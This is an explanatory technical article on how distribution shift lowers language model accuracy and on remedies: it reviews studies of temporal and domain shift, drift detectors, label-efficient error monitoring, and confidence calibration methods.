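# Keeping language models accurate under distribution shift: retraining, prompting, retrieval and uncertainty estimation

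## What distribution shift is and how much accuracy it costs

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word, or piece of a word, comes next. Training sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine those estimates, and the weights normally stay fixed once people start using the model. Anything else that influences an answer comes through the prompt, the text the model receives, which includes the question, any instructions or worked examples, and any documents that a user or software adds. The model's training cutoff is the date after which nothing entered its pretraining data, the large body of general text on which its developers first trained it.

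Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained or tuned a model and the data on which people use it. "Distribution" means how often each kind of input, and each correct answer, occurs. Developers usually test a machine-learning system by shuffling a dataset, training on one part and testing on the rest. That gives a fair estimate of later accuracy only if later data come from the same distribution. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, point out that this condition routinely fails for language models, because developers train them on past text and people then use them on text written afterwards.

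### What can change

The data have two parts that can change: P(x), how often each input x occurs, and P(y | x), which answer y is correct for a given input. P(x) changes when a bank launches a new card and customers start asking about it. P(y | x) changes when a company replaces its chief executive, because the same question, "Who runs this company?", now has a different correct answer. Medicine has many cases of the second kind. *Asking For An Old Friend*, a 2026 study of questions about statutes, describes earlier tests of eight models on medical questions whose verdicts had changed as new evidence came in. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that needed the current verdict, and the models often gave the old one.

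Temporal shift happens when the world and the texts about it change after the training cutoff, as when someone asks a model trained on data up to the spring about an election held in the autumn. Domain shift is a move to a subject, task or style that the training data covered little, as when a model tuned on news stories and film reviews starts receiving messages from bank customers. Class-prior shift is a change in how often each correct answer occurs while the task stays the same. For example, a program that sorts news into four subjects that used to be equally common might now receive mostly sport. Unseen classes are inputs that no available label fits, such as a customer request that matches no entry in the routing menu. The answer options can also change, for instance when someone adds a second option that nearly duplicates the right one. Real cases often combine these shifts. A doctor's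 question about a new drug in an unfamiliar group of patients involves both recent facts and a subject the training data covered little.

### Training stages and kinds of failure

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, define shift separately for each stage of training rather than for the training data as a whole. Developers first pretrain a model on general text, then fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses, then train it further on data such as people's preferences between answers, and sometimes fine-tune it again for a particular job. An input is out of distribution for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data. For example, a coding request in an odd format can resemble plenty of pretraining text but almost nothing in the instruction data. If the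 model then answers badly, its difficulty is in following the instruction, so more facts about programming will not help.

This definition is hard to apply to many models because their developers do not publish the pretraining data. In practice, "in-distribution" usually has the narrower meaning of resembling the data used to tune the model or set its thresholds.

Wrong answers under shift have several causes, which call for different remedies. If a fact is missing from the weights, someone has to supply it in a document or through training. Or the weights may hold both an old fact and its replacement, and the model gives the old one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* with 8,746 changes of office-holder, including heads of state, chief executives and head coaches. For each change, they compared the probabilities a model gave the old and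 new names, first under a plain question and then under one with a date in it. They counted a conflict when the old name was more probable under the plain question and the new name was more probable under the dated one. They excluded records in which the new name had a very low probability even under the dated question.

Across four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, conflicts made up 4.1% to 10.3% of the remaining records. The old name scored higher under the plain question in 53% to 54% of all records, so most of the outdated answers did not meet this strict definition. Putting a date at the start of the question recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of conflicts. These models are small and have no instruction training, so the rates may not hold for larger ones. The distinction still applies to larger models, because marking answers only as right or wrong does not show whether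 a model lacks a fact or would give it in response to a better question.

A model can also fail because the task is unfamiliar. It may have all the facts it needs and still not apply a company's 77 categories of customer request as the company intends. The natural remedies are examples in the prompt or further training. Any of these failures can be accompanied by misplaced confidence. If a model assigns 95% probability to a wrong answer, software that checks the model's confidence is unlikely to reject it, so even a modest loss of accuracy can do harm.

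### Accuracy on newer facts and events

Web text changes measurably from year to year. Thomas and colleagues examined three large pretraining collections with text from 2013 onwards and found that their subjects, grammar and meaning moved steadily away from the first year's. Part of this shift came from how the text was collected, since the largest yearly jump, in 2017, coincided with a decision to crawl more sites. They then trained a separate small model on each year's text and measured its error in predicting the next word on text from every other year. From this they subtracted the error of the model trained on the test year itself, to correct for some years being harder to predict than others. The remaining error grew smoothly with the gap between the years, and it grew faster when the training year came before the test year, as it does when people use models. However, a model can get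 worse at predicting the next word without answering more questions wrongly.

In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) give a detailed month-by-month record of how accurately language models answer questions. Their benchmark, Daily Oracle, turns news into questions about what will happen. For each day from January 2020 to December 2024, they took six articles from a pool of American news outlets, had GPT models write true/false and four-option questions about the new events in them, and had a model discard questions that failed a set of seven criteria. A typical question is which streaming service will carry a certain film by May 2024. The benchmark has 31,510 questions, of which 16,783 are true/false and 14,727 are multiple-choice.

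Eight models answered without any documents. Between the start and end of the period, their average accuracy fell from 64.68% to 50.74% on true/false questions, a relative fall of 21.55%, and from 58.30% to 51.69% on multiple-choice questions, a relative fall of 11.33%. Guessing would give 50% and 25%, respectively. The size of the fall depends somewhat on the endpoints. Averaging the eight models' whole-year figures gives a larger multiple-choice fall, from 57.6% in 2020 to 48.2% in 2024. Dai and colleagues also counted refusals as errors, and two Mistral models declined to predict so often that they ended below chance on true/false questions. Without those two, the yearly average falls from 66.7% to 57.2%, a smaller but still clear decline.

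The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and five smaller open models, so the figures describe systems from 2023 and 2024. The cutoff did not have a uniform effect. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by about 4% per year before its cutoff and by almost 19% per year after it, but its true/false accuracy fell faster before the cutoff than after.

Dai and colleagues also gave the models news articles, using a keyword search to pick the five most relevant ones published before the day the answer became known. Recent articles often raised accuracy, but it still declined over time. Llama-3-8B sometimes scored lower with articles from before its own cutoff than with none. In a last test, the models received the article each question came from, which made the task reading comprehension rather than prediction. Most models reached roughly 90% accuracy, but most still did slightly worse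 on later articles. Dai and colleagues attribute this remaining decline to outdated internal representations of language and argue for continued pretraining.

### Rising difficulty and leakage as explanations

That last inference is weaker than the rest. A missing fact cannot explain a decline when the answer is on the page, but harder questions or articles could, and the study has no check that would rule them out. Harder questions could also explain why accuracy on multiple-choice questions starts to fall faster around September 2021 for all the models, although their known cutoffs range from that month to July 2024. Dai and colleagues suggest instead that many training collections overrepresent text from before that date, which would produce the same pattern. They also tried true/false questions from public forecasting sites and found no clear trend, which they attribute to poor questions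 and thin coverage of the early years.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give a subjective estimate that over 90% of the Daily Oracle questions are too specific for anyone to have asked before the event. They also trained a small 2021 language model to pick answers from the wording alone, using data split by date. It reached up to 80% on the four-option questions, better than almost every model in the original study managed in any year. A Daily Oracle score is therefore a poor measure of what a model knows about the news. It is less clear that cues in the wording could cause a decline in accuracy, because they would have to weaken over the years, and the only documented change in how the questions were written, a switch to newer GPT models, did not come until October 2024.

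Leakage, meaning that a model has already seen an answer it is supposed to predict, affects Daily Oracle scores both before and after the training cutoff. Stated cutoffs are approximate, so Paleka and colleagues advise leaving a margin of a few months after them. Any leakage past the cutoff would raise the later scores and hide part of a decline. The early scores are high because the model was trained on news from that period. Daily Oracle therefore compares recall before the cutoff with prediction after it, and its trend does not measure the decline of a single skill.

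*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of harder questions from that of missing knowledge more cleanly, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. It measures accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (0 is perfect, and always answering 50% earns 0.25). On questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data reached about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204. The two models scored similarly on events that neither could have seen. Human forecasters found the older and newer questions about equally hard, with early predictions that scored 0.232 and 0.243. Models therefore do lose accuracy past their cutoff, but how much of the Daily Oracle trend this explains is unknown.

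Current models show the same loss. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 9,000 four-option questions about Chinese and American finance, sorted by the month in which each fact became public. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, showed a significant decline in accuracy. The decline sometimes began before the cutoff. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy started falling with facts from October 2025, eight months before its official cutoff of June 2026. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that accuracy declined roughly linearly with the year of a medical guideline, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. A plausible reason is that recent facts have had less time to be repeated in other texts.

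The financial study also shows how much correcting for difficulty can change the result. When asked to recall companies' quarterly earnings per share, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 87.33% of the time for results published before its accuracy began to decline and 31.33% of the time for those published after the decline had levelled off. An older model, Qwen2.5-72B, also did worse on the later set. Subtracting Qwen's drop to correct for difficulty reduces Sol's from 56 points to 46.67. The same correction reduces Haiku 5.5's drop from nearly 11 points to less than one.

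Accuracy also does not always fall as the material gets newer. Thomas and colleagues tested two GPT-5.6 models on benchmarks of dated material and found that accuracy fell over the years on a benchmark that asks for scientific citations but rose on one built from news articles.

### Accuracy losses from other shifts

Time is only one source of shift. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several sources on the same models. It studied decision models, which return a probability for each option in a fixed list. The software numbers the options in the prompt, writes the start of the model's reply, and reads the probability that each option's number comes next. The main models were Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, which have 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and are very small by current standards.

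Four tasks served as in-distribution data: sorting news by subject (AG News), judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), answering yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and answering school science questions (ARC-Challenge). Ten shifted test sets covered the other kinds of change. The study later tests shift detectors, confidence estimates, rules for abstaining and model updates, but the accuracies below are for the models before any of these were applied.

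| Kind of shift | Test set | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Four in-distribution tasks | 73.3% | 91.1% |
| Domain | Banking77: customer requests, 77 options | 18.4% | 55.4% |
| Domain | Financial news on Twitter, 20 options | 27.6% | 60.2% |
| Domain | MMLU: exam questions, 4 options | 43.4% | 71.0% |
| Class prior | AG News, imbalance ratio 10 | 81.7% | 92.3% |
| Class prior | AG News, imbalance ratio 100 | 78.0% | 86.3% |
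| Unseen classes | CLINC150: half the requests fit no listed intent | 68.0% | 86.8% |
| Answer options | Options in a different order | 70.6% | 92.6% |
| Answer options | Labels reworded | 70.6% | 89.5% |
| Answer options | Near-duplicate option added | 59.3% | 89.7% |
| Answer options | Correct option removed | 0% by design | 0% by design |

The Banking77 losses, 55 points for the smaller model and 36 for the larger, are the most striking and need the most care, because they come from comparing one task with four different ones. Choosing among 77 options is harder than choosing among two or four, whatever the training. A fine-tuned version of the smaller model scored 18.6% with all 77 options and 81.2% when Saeed and colleagues cut the list to five. Another comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of unfamiliarity. An earlier study fine-tuned the same small model on a mixture that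 included customer requests, and it reached 54.9% on Banking77. Saeed and colleagues fine-tuned theirs in a similar way without such data, and it reached 20.4%. The gap in the training data may therefore account for roughly 35 points, and the harder task for the rest of the distance to 73.3%.

Saeed and colleagues conclude that class-prior shift did not lower accuracy at either model size. Overall accuracy is the sum of π_k × a_k, where π_k is the fraction of inputs in class k and a_k is the fraction of those inputs the model gets right. Changing the class frequencies changes this sum only if some classes are harder than others. Suppose a model gets 95% of one class right and 75% of another. Its accuracy is 85% when the two classes are equally common, rises to 93% when nine in ten inputs come from the easier class, and falls to 77% when nine in ten come from the harder one.

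The table does not quite show which of these happened. AG News is easier than the average of the four in-distribution tasks, so 73.3% and 91.1% are the wrong baselines for it. The larger model also scored 86.3% under the strongest imbalance, which is below its in-distribution average and six points below its score under the milder imbalance. A safer reading is that class-prior shift reduced accuracy only slightly here compared with a new domain.

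Changes to the answer options mostly hurt the smaller model. With a near-duplicate option, it scored 14 points below its in-distribution average, while the larger model scored 1.4 points below its own. That test had about 200 items, so a difference of one or two points means little. Removing the correct option is a different kind of change, because the only good response is then to decline to answer.

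### Three families of remedy

Methods for keeping a model accurate fall into three families. The first leaves the model as it is, but detects harmful shifts, estimates which answers are likely to be wrong and withholds those. The second changes the model's input, through the wording and examples in the prompt or by adding current documents to it. The third changes the weights, with anything from a brief fine-tuning run to retraining from scratch. The families are not interchangeable, because each has different limits. Withholding an answer prevents an error but doesn't produce a correct answer. Wang and colleagues argue that adjusting the weights on unlabelled incoming questions cannot add a fact that neither the weights nor the questions contain.

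## Detecting a shift that lowers accuracy

Most inputs to a deployed model arrive without correct answers, so its accuracy can fall without anyone noticing. Its operators can monitor signals such as the inputs, the model's answers and its confidence in them, and they can pay for correct answers to a small sample.

### Setting up a monitor

A monitor needs a reference period, a stretch of use when labelled samples showed acceptable accuracy. (A label is the correct answer to an input, usually supplied by a person.) The period should include the usual variation in traffic. If it covers only weekdays, every weekend will look like a shift. The operator then chooses what to watch and sets an alarm level for it. A low level gives early warnings but also many false alarms.

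An alarm shows only that something has changed. To find out whether accuracy has fallen, the operator labels a random sample of recent inputs and compares the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy in the reference period. A small sample can reliably detect only a large drop. If true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from 100 labels has a standard error of 4 points, so it will usually fall between 72% and 88%. Halving the standard error takes 400 labels.

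### Detectors of change

A detector can compare inputs by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts. Texts with similar content usually have similar embeddings, so the detector measures how far a new input's embedding is from those of the most similar reference inputs. In their study of small decision models, Saeed and colleagues averaged the model's final-layer activations over the words of each input, stored the results for 400 reference inputs, and measured each new input's distance from its ten nearest neighbours among them. They left the answer options out of the embedding, so this detector does not respond to rewording or reordering of the options.

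One unusual input is weak evidence of a shift, so the monitor adds up evidence over time. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total from a series of numbers, such as these distances or the model's confidence in each answer. It converts each number to z, which is how many standard deviations the number is from the reference average, counted as positive in the worrying direction. The total is S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − 0.5). Subtracting 0.5, the allowance that Saeed and colleagues used, brings the total back towards zero while traffic is normal. If confidence settles one standard deviation below its reference average, the total rises by about 0.5 per input and reaches an alarm level of 10 after about 20 inputs.

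A chi-squared test on predicted labels uses only the model's answers. It compares O_k, the number of predictions in a recent window that fall in class k, with E_k, the number expected from the reference frequencies. The statistic is the sum of (O_k − E_k)² / E_k over the classes. Suppose four news subjects were equally common in the reference period, so each should receive 12.5 of the next 50 predictions, but the model predicts them 30, 8, 6 and 6 times. The four terms are 24.5, 1.62, 3.38 and 3.38, which add up to 32.9. If the class frequencies had not changed, the statistic would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time, so they have almost certainly changed.

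The critical value of 7.8 is right for a single test, but a monitor repeats the test many times. Checking eight separate windows at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm in about a third of unshifted streams. Saeed and colleagues therefore simulated 200 streams of inputs without any shift and chose, for each detector, an alarm level that it exceeded in at most 5% of them. That 5% limit applies to a stream of a few hundred inputs, so a service that handles 100,000 inputs a day would have a dozen or more false alarms in that time at the same setting.

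To test the detectors, they built streams of 400 inputs. The first 200 were in-distribution, and a quarter, half or all of the last 200 came from a shifted test set. They ran 50 streams for each test set and each of these fractions. For the streams whose last 200 inputs were all shifted, the table gives the percentage in which each detector raised an alarm, first for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and then for the 4-billion-parameter one. Confidence is the probability of the model's top answer.

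| Detector | New domain | Unseen classes | Class prior | Answer options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on confidence | 98 / 97 | 98 / 94 | 0 / 0 | 34 / 8 | 2 / 5 |
| CUSUM on embedding distance | 97 / 98 | 98 / 98 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 6 / 5 |
| Chi-squared on predicted labels | 97 / 94 | 94 / 98 | 95 / 99 | 70 / 64 | 6 / 10 |

Embedding distance detected a new domain after 11 or 12 inputs on average and unseen classes after 6 or 7. Confidence took longer in the larger model, at 22 inputs for a new domain and 70 for unseen classes. Neither measure detected class-prior shift, because each input still resembled the reference data and the models stayed as confident as before. The chi-squared test detected it after about 36 inputs, but its detection rate fell to 80% and 86% when only half the inputs came from the shifted set. Changes to the answer options were the hardest to detect,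 but a detector is least necessary for them, since the operator usually makes these changes and can test the model beforehand.

Saeed and colleagues conclude that their simulated alarm levels are somewhat optimistic from the chi-squared test's false-alarm rates of 6% and 10%, which are above the 5% target. This evidence is weak. Each rate comes from 50 fresh streams, so a 10% rate is five false alarms instead of the two or three expected at 5%, and the twelve rates they report across all detectors and both models average 5.2%.

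### Why a change need not be harmful

The class-prior shifts that only the chi-squared test could detect barely lowered accuracy. An operator who ran the test would have received an alarm in nearly every such stream, labelled a sample, and found little to repair. The alarm is still useful because accuracy falls when harder classes become more common, but the test cannot identify which classes are harder.

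Distance from the reference data is no better at measuring how much a shift harms accuracy. Saeed and colleagues trained a model to predict errors from distance measures alone. It ranked a wrong answer as riskier than a right one 54% of the time for the smaller decision model and 50% of the time for the larger one, and guessing would give 50%. Some unfamiliar inputs were easy, including many of the requests with unseen classes. The models also gave wrong answers with high confidence to some exam questions that closely resembled the reference data.

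Temporal shift can also lower accuracy without changing anything these detectors measure. After a company replaces its chief executive, for example, users ask the same question and the model gives the same answer with the same confidence as in the reference period, but the answer is now wrong. To find the error, someone has to compare the answer with a current source.

### Estimating the error rate from a few human labels

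Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, monitor the error rate itself. Their method should raise an alarm when the average error rate since monitoring began exceeds the reference rate by more than a chosen tolerance. At each step people label a few inputs, and a second model labels many more. The second model's labels are cheap but may be biased, so the method uses the human labels to measure the bias:

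estimated error rate = (error rate by model labels on the large set) + (error rate by human labels − error rate by model labels, both on the small set)

Suppose the second model's labels give an error rate of 12% on 1,500 inputs. On another 100 inputs, the human labels show 18 errors and the second model's labels show 10. Adding this difference of 8 percentage points to the 12% gives an estimate of 20%.

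This estimate is right on average however poor the labelling model is. A good labelling model makes it more precise, because the correction varies less from sample to sample when the two sets of labels largely agree. To control how much the model labels count, the method multiplies both terms that use them by a weight η. The best weight is Cov(u, ũ) / ((1 + n/N) Var(ũ)), where u is the error according to human labels, ũ is the error according to model labels, and n and N are the numbers of inputs with each kind of label. The method estimates this weight from recent steps. If u and ũ are uncorrelated, η is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

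Zhang and colleagues then compute an upper bound on the reference error rate and a lower bound on the current average, and raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. The lower bound holds at all steps simultaneously with a chosen probability so, unlike with the textbook chi-squared test, the operator can check it after every input without accumulating false alarms.

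They describe this guarantee as free of assumptions, meaning that it holds for any shift and however accurate the labelling model is. It does require people to label a random sample of that step's inputs, and it treats their labels as correct. A team that labelled only the answers its users complained about would not have a random sample and would overestimate the error rate.

In the language-model test, Qwen2-VL-2B answered questions from several benchmarks, with one true label and 15 model labels per step. From step 200, Zhang and colleagues introduced harder questions that a larger model had got wrong. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised its alarm at about step 500, and the human-label method at about step 530. The combined method therefore used about 7,500 model labels to save about 30 human ones, which is worthwhile only where human labels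 are very expensive or time is short. A stronger labelling model brings the alarm forward. With the weight set adaptively, the alarm came on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

The default setting in these experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, and a stricter setting would lengthen the delays. Averaging over the entire monitoring period also delays the alarm when accuracy falls after a long period of being high. If a model errs on 10% of inputs for 900 steps and on 20% after that, the average takes another 900 steps to reach 15%. Restarting the average every month would shorten the delay, but each restart adds a new chance of a false alarm.

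### Monitoring without labels

Sometimes the correct answer arrives too late to be useful, as when a hospital model predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, D3M, that uses disagreement among plausible models instead. Many models can fit the same training data about equally well. If they give different predictions for a new input, the training data did not determine the answer, and the deployed model may be among those that are wrong.

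Training several complete models would take a lot of computation, so D3M uses one network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over the score of each class. Each random draw from this layer acts as a slightly different model. To calibrate the monitor, D3M repeatedly takes a batch of unlabelled reference inputs, draws many sets of predictions for it, and records the largest share of the batch on which any one set differs from the deployed model's predictions. In use, it computes the same figure for a batch of live inputs, without labels or the original training data, and raises an alarm if the result is higher than, say, 90% of the reference figures.

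D3M's theory assumes that the correct answer to an input stays the same, so it doesn't cover the replaced chief executive, where every plausible model trained on the old data would agree on the old name. In the implementation, draws from the last layer alone differ very little, so Nguyen and colleagues rescale the probabilities and then sample each predicted class from them. Part of the measured disagreement therefore reflects ordinary low confidence, and the monitor is likely to miss errors that the model makes confidently.

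D3M was tested on images, tabular heart-disease data and hospital records, but not on language models. The reported results are detection rates on batches of a fixed size, so they don't show how long D3M takes to detect a shift. With 50 inputs per batch and a false-alarm rate below 10%, it detected 99% of shifts to tissue slides from other hospitals, 74% of shifts to a newly collected version of a standard image dataset, and 69% of shifts in the heart-disease data. With ten inputs, the rates were 89%, 40% and 38%. Results varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for the heart-disease data even at the larger batch size.

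The hospital records are the more relevant test, because they include a change that did little harm. A model that Nguyen and colleagues trained on data from before 2018 lost almost no accuracy in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to other ages, performance fell, and D3M and every rival method raised alarms. The idea is promising but untested for language models, and a company that rents its model through an API cannot add the special last layer.

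### Monitoring traffic that engineers cannot read

Privacy rules can prevent a company's engineers from seeing what its users ask, which makes it hard to tell whether test questions resemble real ones. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, Microsoft's system for this problem in an office suite with hundreds of millions of users. Inside a protected environment, a language model assigns each interaction a value for each of 17 descriptors, such as intent, subject and tone. Software measures four more directly, including query length and language. Only these 21 descriptors leave the environment, and scheduled jobs turn them into daily counts.

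ProxyDrift compares these counts with those for a test set, one descriptor at a time. It measures the distance d between the two distributions, then randomly shuffles the test set's frequencies among the categories many times to find the average distance expected by chance. The alignment score is 1 − d / (average shuffled distance), with a minimum of 0. For example, a distance of 0.3 and a shuffled average of 0.6 give a score of 0.5. The overall score is an average of the descriptors' scores, using weights that experts initially choose. The system reduces the weights of descriptors that largely duplicate others.

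For requests to create Excel files, Levit and colleagues compared a week of traffic from April 2026 with the company's existing hand-written test set. The alignment score was 0.284, which they class as bad. They then sampled about 1,000 combinations of descriptors from the traffic statistics and had a language model write a query for each. This synthetic set scored 0.917, which is high partly because they sampled it from the distribution they compared it with.

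A language model graded the accuracy of the Excel agent's work from 1 to 5, and the average grade was 4.29 on the old test set and 3.71 on the synthetic one. Levit and colleagues take this as a sign that the old set had inflated the scores. The gap is not evidence that accuracy fell over time, because the company had assembled the old set to cover the product's functions rather than to mirror its use, so it may have been unrepresentative from the start. Machine-written queries might also be harder for other reasons.

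Descriptors can also point to the cause of a problem. In a study of 2,346 questions about Excel files, users more often disliked answers to questions that depended on formulas, filters, charts or cell styling. None of the four differences was significant at the two-sided 5% level, but they led engineers to check the model's input and find that the software had been dropping some of this information to save space. After a fix, a check of five disliked answers of each type found that three formula answers, two filter answers, two styling answers and one chart answer had become satisfactory.

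The system depends on the classifying model applying its categories consistently. Levit and colleagues checked this by generating queries from sets of descriptors, classifying those queries and measuring how far the resulting descriptors differed from the originals. Rewriting unclear categories cut the average difference from 0.282 to 0.158 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the classifying model is likely to produce an apparent shift the same day, so operators should reclassify some reference traffic with the new model before trusting the comparison.

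### Test sets that go out of date

A test set that once matched real use gives a less reliable estimate of current accuracy as it ages. Thomas and colleagues measured how quickly this happens with 19 open models and 12 datasets of dated examples, on subjects including medicine, law, patents and computer security. They used each model's score on one year's examples to predict its score on a later year's. The prediction error grew steadily as the gap widened from one year to eight, and the largest errors grew the most. On a coding benchmark with monthly data, the error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled when the most recent available score was 12 months old instead of one.

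Most benchmarks report a single average over examples of all ages. Thomas and colleagues argue that anyone who uses such a score to choose a model is forecasting how the model will perform, and that ignoring the dates makes the forecast worse. Using the latest year's score to forecast the next year's reduced the average error by about a third compared with using the average of all earlier years. The reduction was about a fifth with monthly data and 45% on the coding benchmark.

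At monthly intervals, forecasting methods that use the whole series did even better. One of the simplest is exponential smoothing, in which each new forecast is α × (latest score) + (1 − α) × (previous forecast), where α is between 0 and 1. If the previous forecast was 80%, the latest score is 70% and α is 0.4, the new forecast is 76%. These methods may do better because one month has few examples, so its score is noisy, and smoothing keeps some information from earlier months.

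If accuracy has been falling by a point a month, the average over the past two years is too high a baseline for next month, and a monitor's alarm may reflect only the known decline. A forecast from the dated scores is a better baseline, and a result well below it suggests a new problem. The operator can make this forecast only if the test examples keep their dates and new ones arrive regularly.

Forecasts also help with choosing between models, though a more accurate forecast does not always lead to a better choice. With yearly data, the methods that took dates into account roughly halved how often the chosen model scored more than two points below the best one available. With monthly data, forecasts based only on the latest score were more accurate than those based on the historical average, but they did not lead to better choices. Thomas and colleagues explain that much of the error that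 using the latest score removed was common to all the models. An unusually hard month lowers every model's score without changing their ranking.

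## Estimating how likely an answer is to be wrong

A monitor tracks the error rate of a whole stream, but a system also has to judge each answer as it comes. To do this, it needs a risk score, a number that ranks answers by how likely they are to be wrong. Many methods report a confidence, which is the estimated probability that an answer is right. Subtracting the confidence from 1 gives a risk score. The system can then withhold the riskiest answers or look up documents for them.

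### How to compute a score

Some scores need almost no extra computation because they use the probabilities that a model already calculates as it writes. When the answer is one option from a list, the option's probability serves as the confidence score. A longer answer consists of many tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and multiplying their probabilities gives longer answers lower scores. At 95% per token, an answer of two tokens scores 90% and an answer of twenty scores 36%. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean, which is 95% in both cases. A low token probability may also reflect doubt about the wording rather than the fact, because one meaning can be worded in many ways (*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, 2026). Some providers do not let users see the probabilities, which rules out these scores.

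Stated confidence doesn't require access to token probabilities. The software asks the model how likely its answer is to be correct and reads the number in the reply. A variant, P(True), asks whether the answer is true or false and uses the probability of the token "True", so it needs that access. Each method usually takes one short extra request. However, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) points out that stated confidence can require a second full response from a reasoning model.

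Software can also estimate confidence by asking a model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measuring the share of samples that reach the same final answer. If eight of ten solutions to a sum give 42, the confidence in 42 is 80%. Ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one. The method works with any model that returns text, but the software must recognise when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but hard for paragraphs.

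Semantic entropy extends the idea to free text. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample several answers to a question and group them by meaning. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, compares the answers in pairs. Two answers share a group only if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It is Paris" do. The score is the entropy of the groups, −Σ p_c ln p_c, where p_c is the share of samples in group c. Ten samples score 0 if they all fall in one group, 0.80 if they split into groups of seven, two and one, and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning.

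High semantic entropy is a sign of confabulation, Farquhar and colleagues' term for an arbitrary wrong answer. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than token-level confidence. It cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time, such as naming a chief executive who has since been replaced.

The last option is to train a classifier to predict errors. Developers run the model on questions with known answers, record its activations (the numbers that its layers compute), and fit a small classifier, or probe, to predict from them whether the answer is wrong. A probe adds very little computation and can run before the model generates any text. But it needs labelled examples and access to the activations, which companies that rent out models rarely provide. Saeed and colleagues used output probabilities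 instead, fitting a logistic regression to features such as the top option's probability, its margin over the runner-up and the number of options.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence is well calibrated if answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error measures the departure from this. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin:

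expected calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 60 are right, and another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 55 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.30 and 0.05. Each group holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175.

A low calibration error does not mean that a model's confidence can be used to tell wrong answers from right ones. A model that is right 83% of the time could report 83% confidence on every answer and have a calibration error of zero. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, found nearly this in a 30-billion-parameter model that they had trained to state its confidence before reasoning. Its calibration error on maths problems was only 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right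 answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The reverse can also happen, since halving every confidence score ruins calibration without changing how the answers are ranked.

Temperature scaling is the standard repair for poor calibration. It divides each option's score s_k, the logarithm of its probability, by a constant T and converts the results back into probabilities:

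P(k) = exp(s_k / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Setting the temperature, T, above 1 makes the model less confident. For example, a T of 2 changes the probabilities of two options from 95% and 5% to 81% and 19%. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled examples, and applying it then takes almost no extra computation. The most likely option stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

Rescaling scores by a single constant cannot add information that the scores lack. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, used labels to apply temperature scaling and a similar correction to small models. Calibration error fell, but one Llama model's confidences ended up between 44% and 56%. This narrow range may have been accurate, although they count it as a defect, because the stated confidences of their 3-billion-parameter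 Llama had an AUROC of only 0.51 before correction, which gives little reason to trust one answer more than another.

### How the scores compare on long answers

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores on 685,000 responses to science and maths questions from up to 20 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only agreement among ten sampled answers per prompt was well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered at a few high values whether or not the answer was right. Multiplying together a confidence for every token gave almost every long answer a score near zero.

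Training a model to follow instructions often made it put nearly all its probability on one option, so its confidence was almost the same on every question. This is why P(True) failed, and it affects plain token probabilities too. Reasoning did not reliably fix the problem. The gpt-oss and Magistral models settled on an option early and still put nearly all their probability on it, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options and kept more useful probabilities. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers have not published enough detail to test it.

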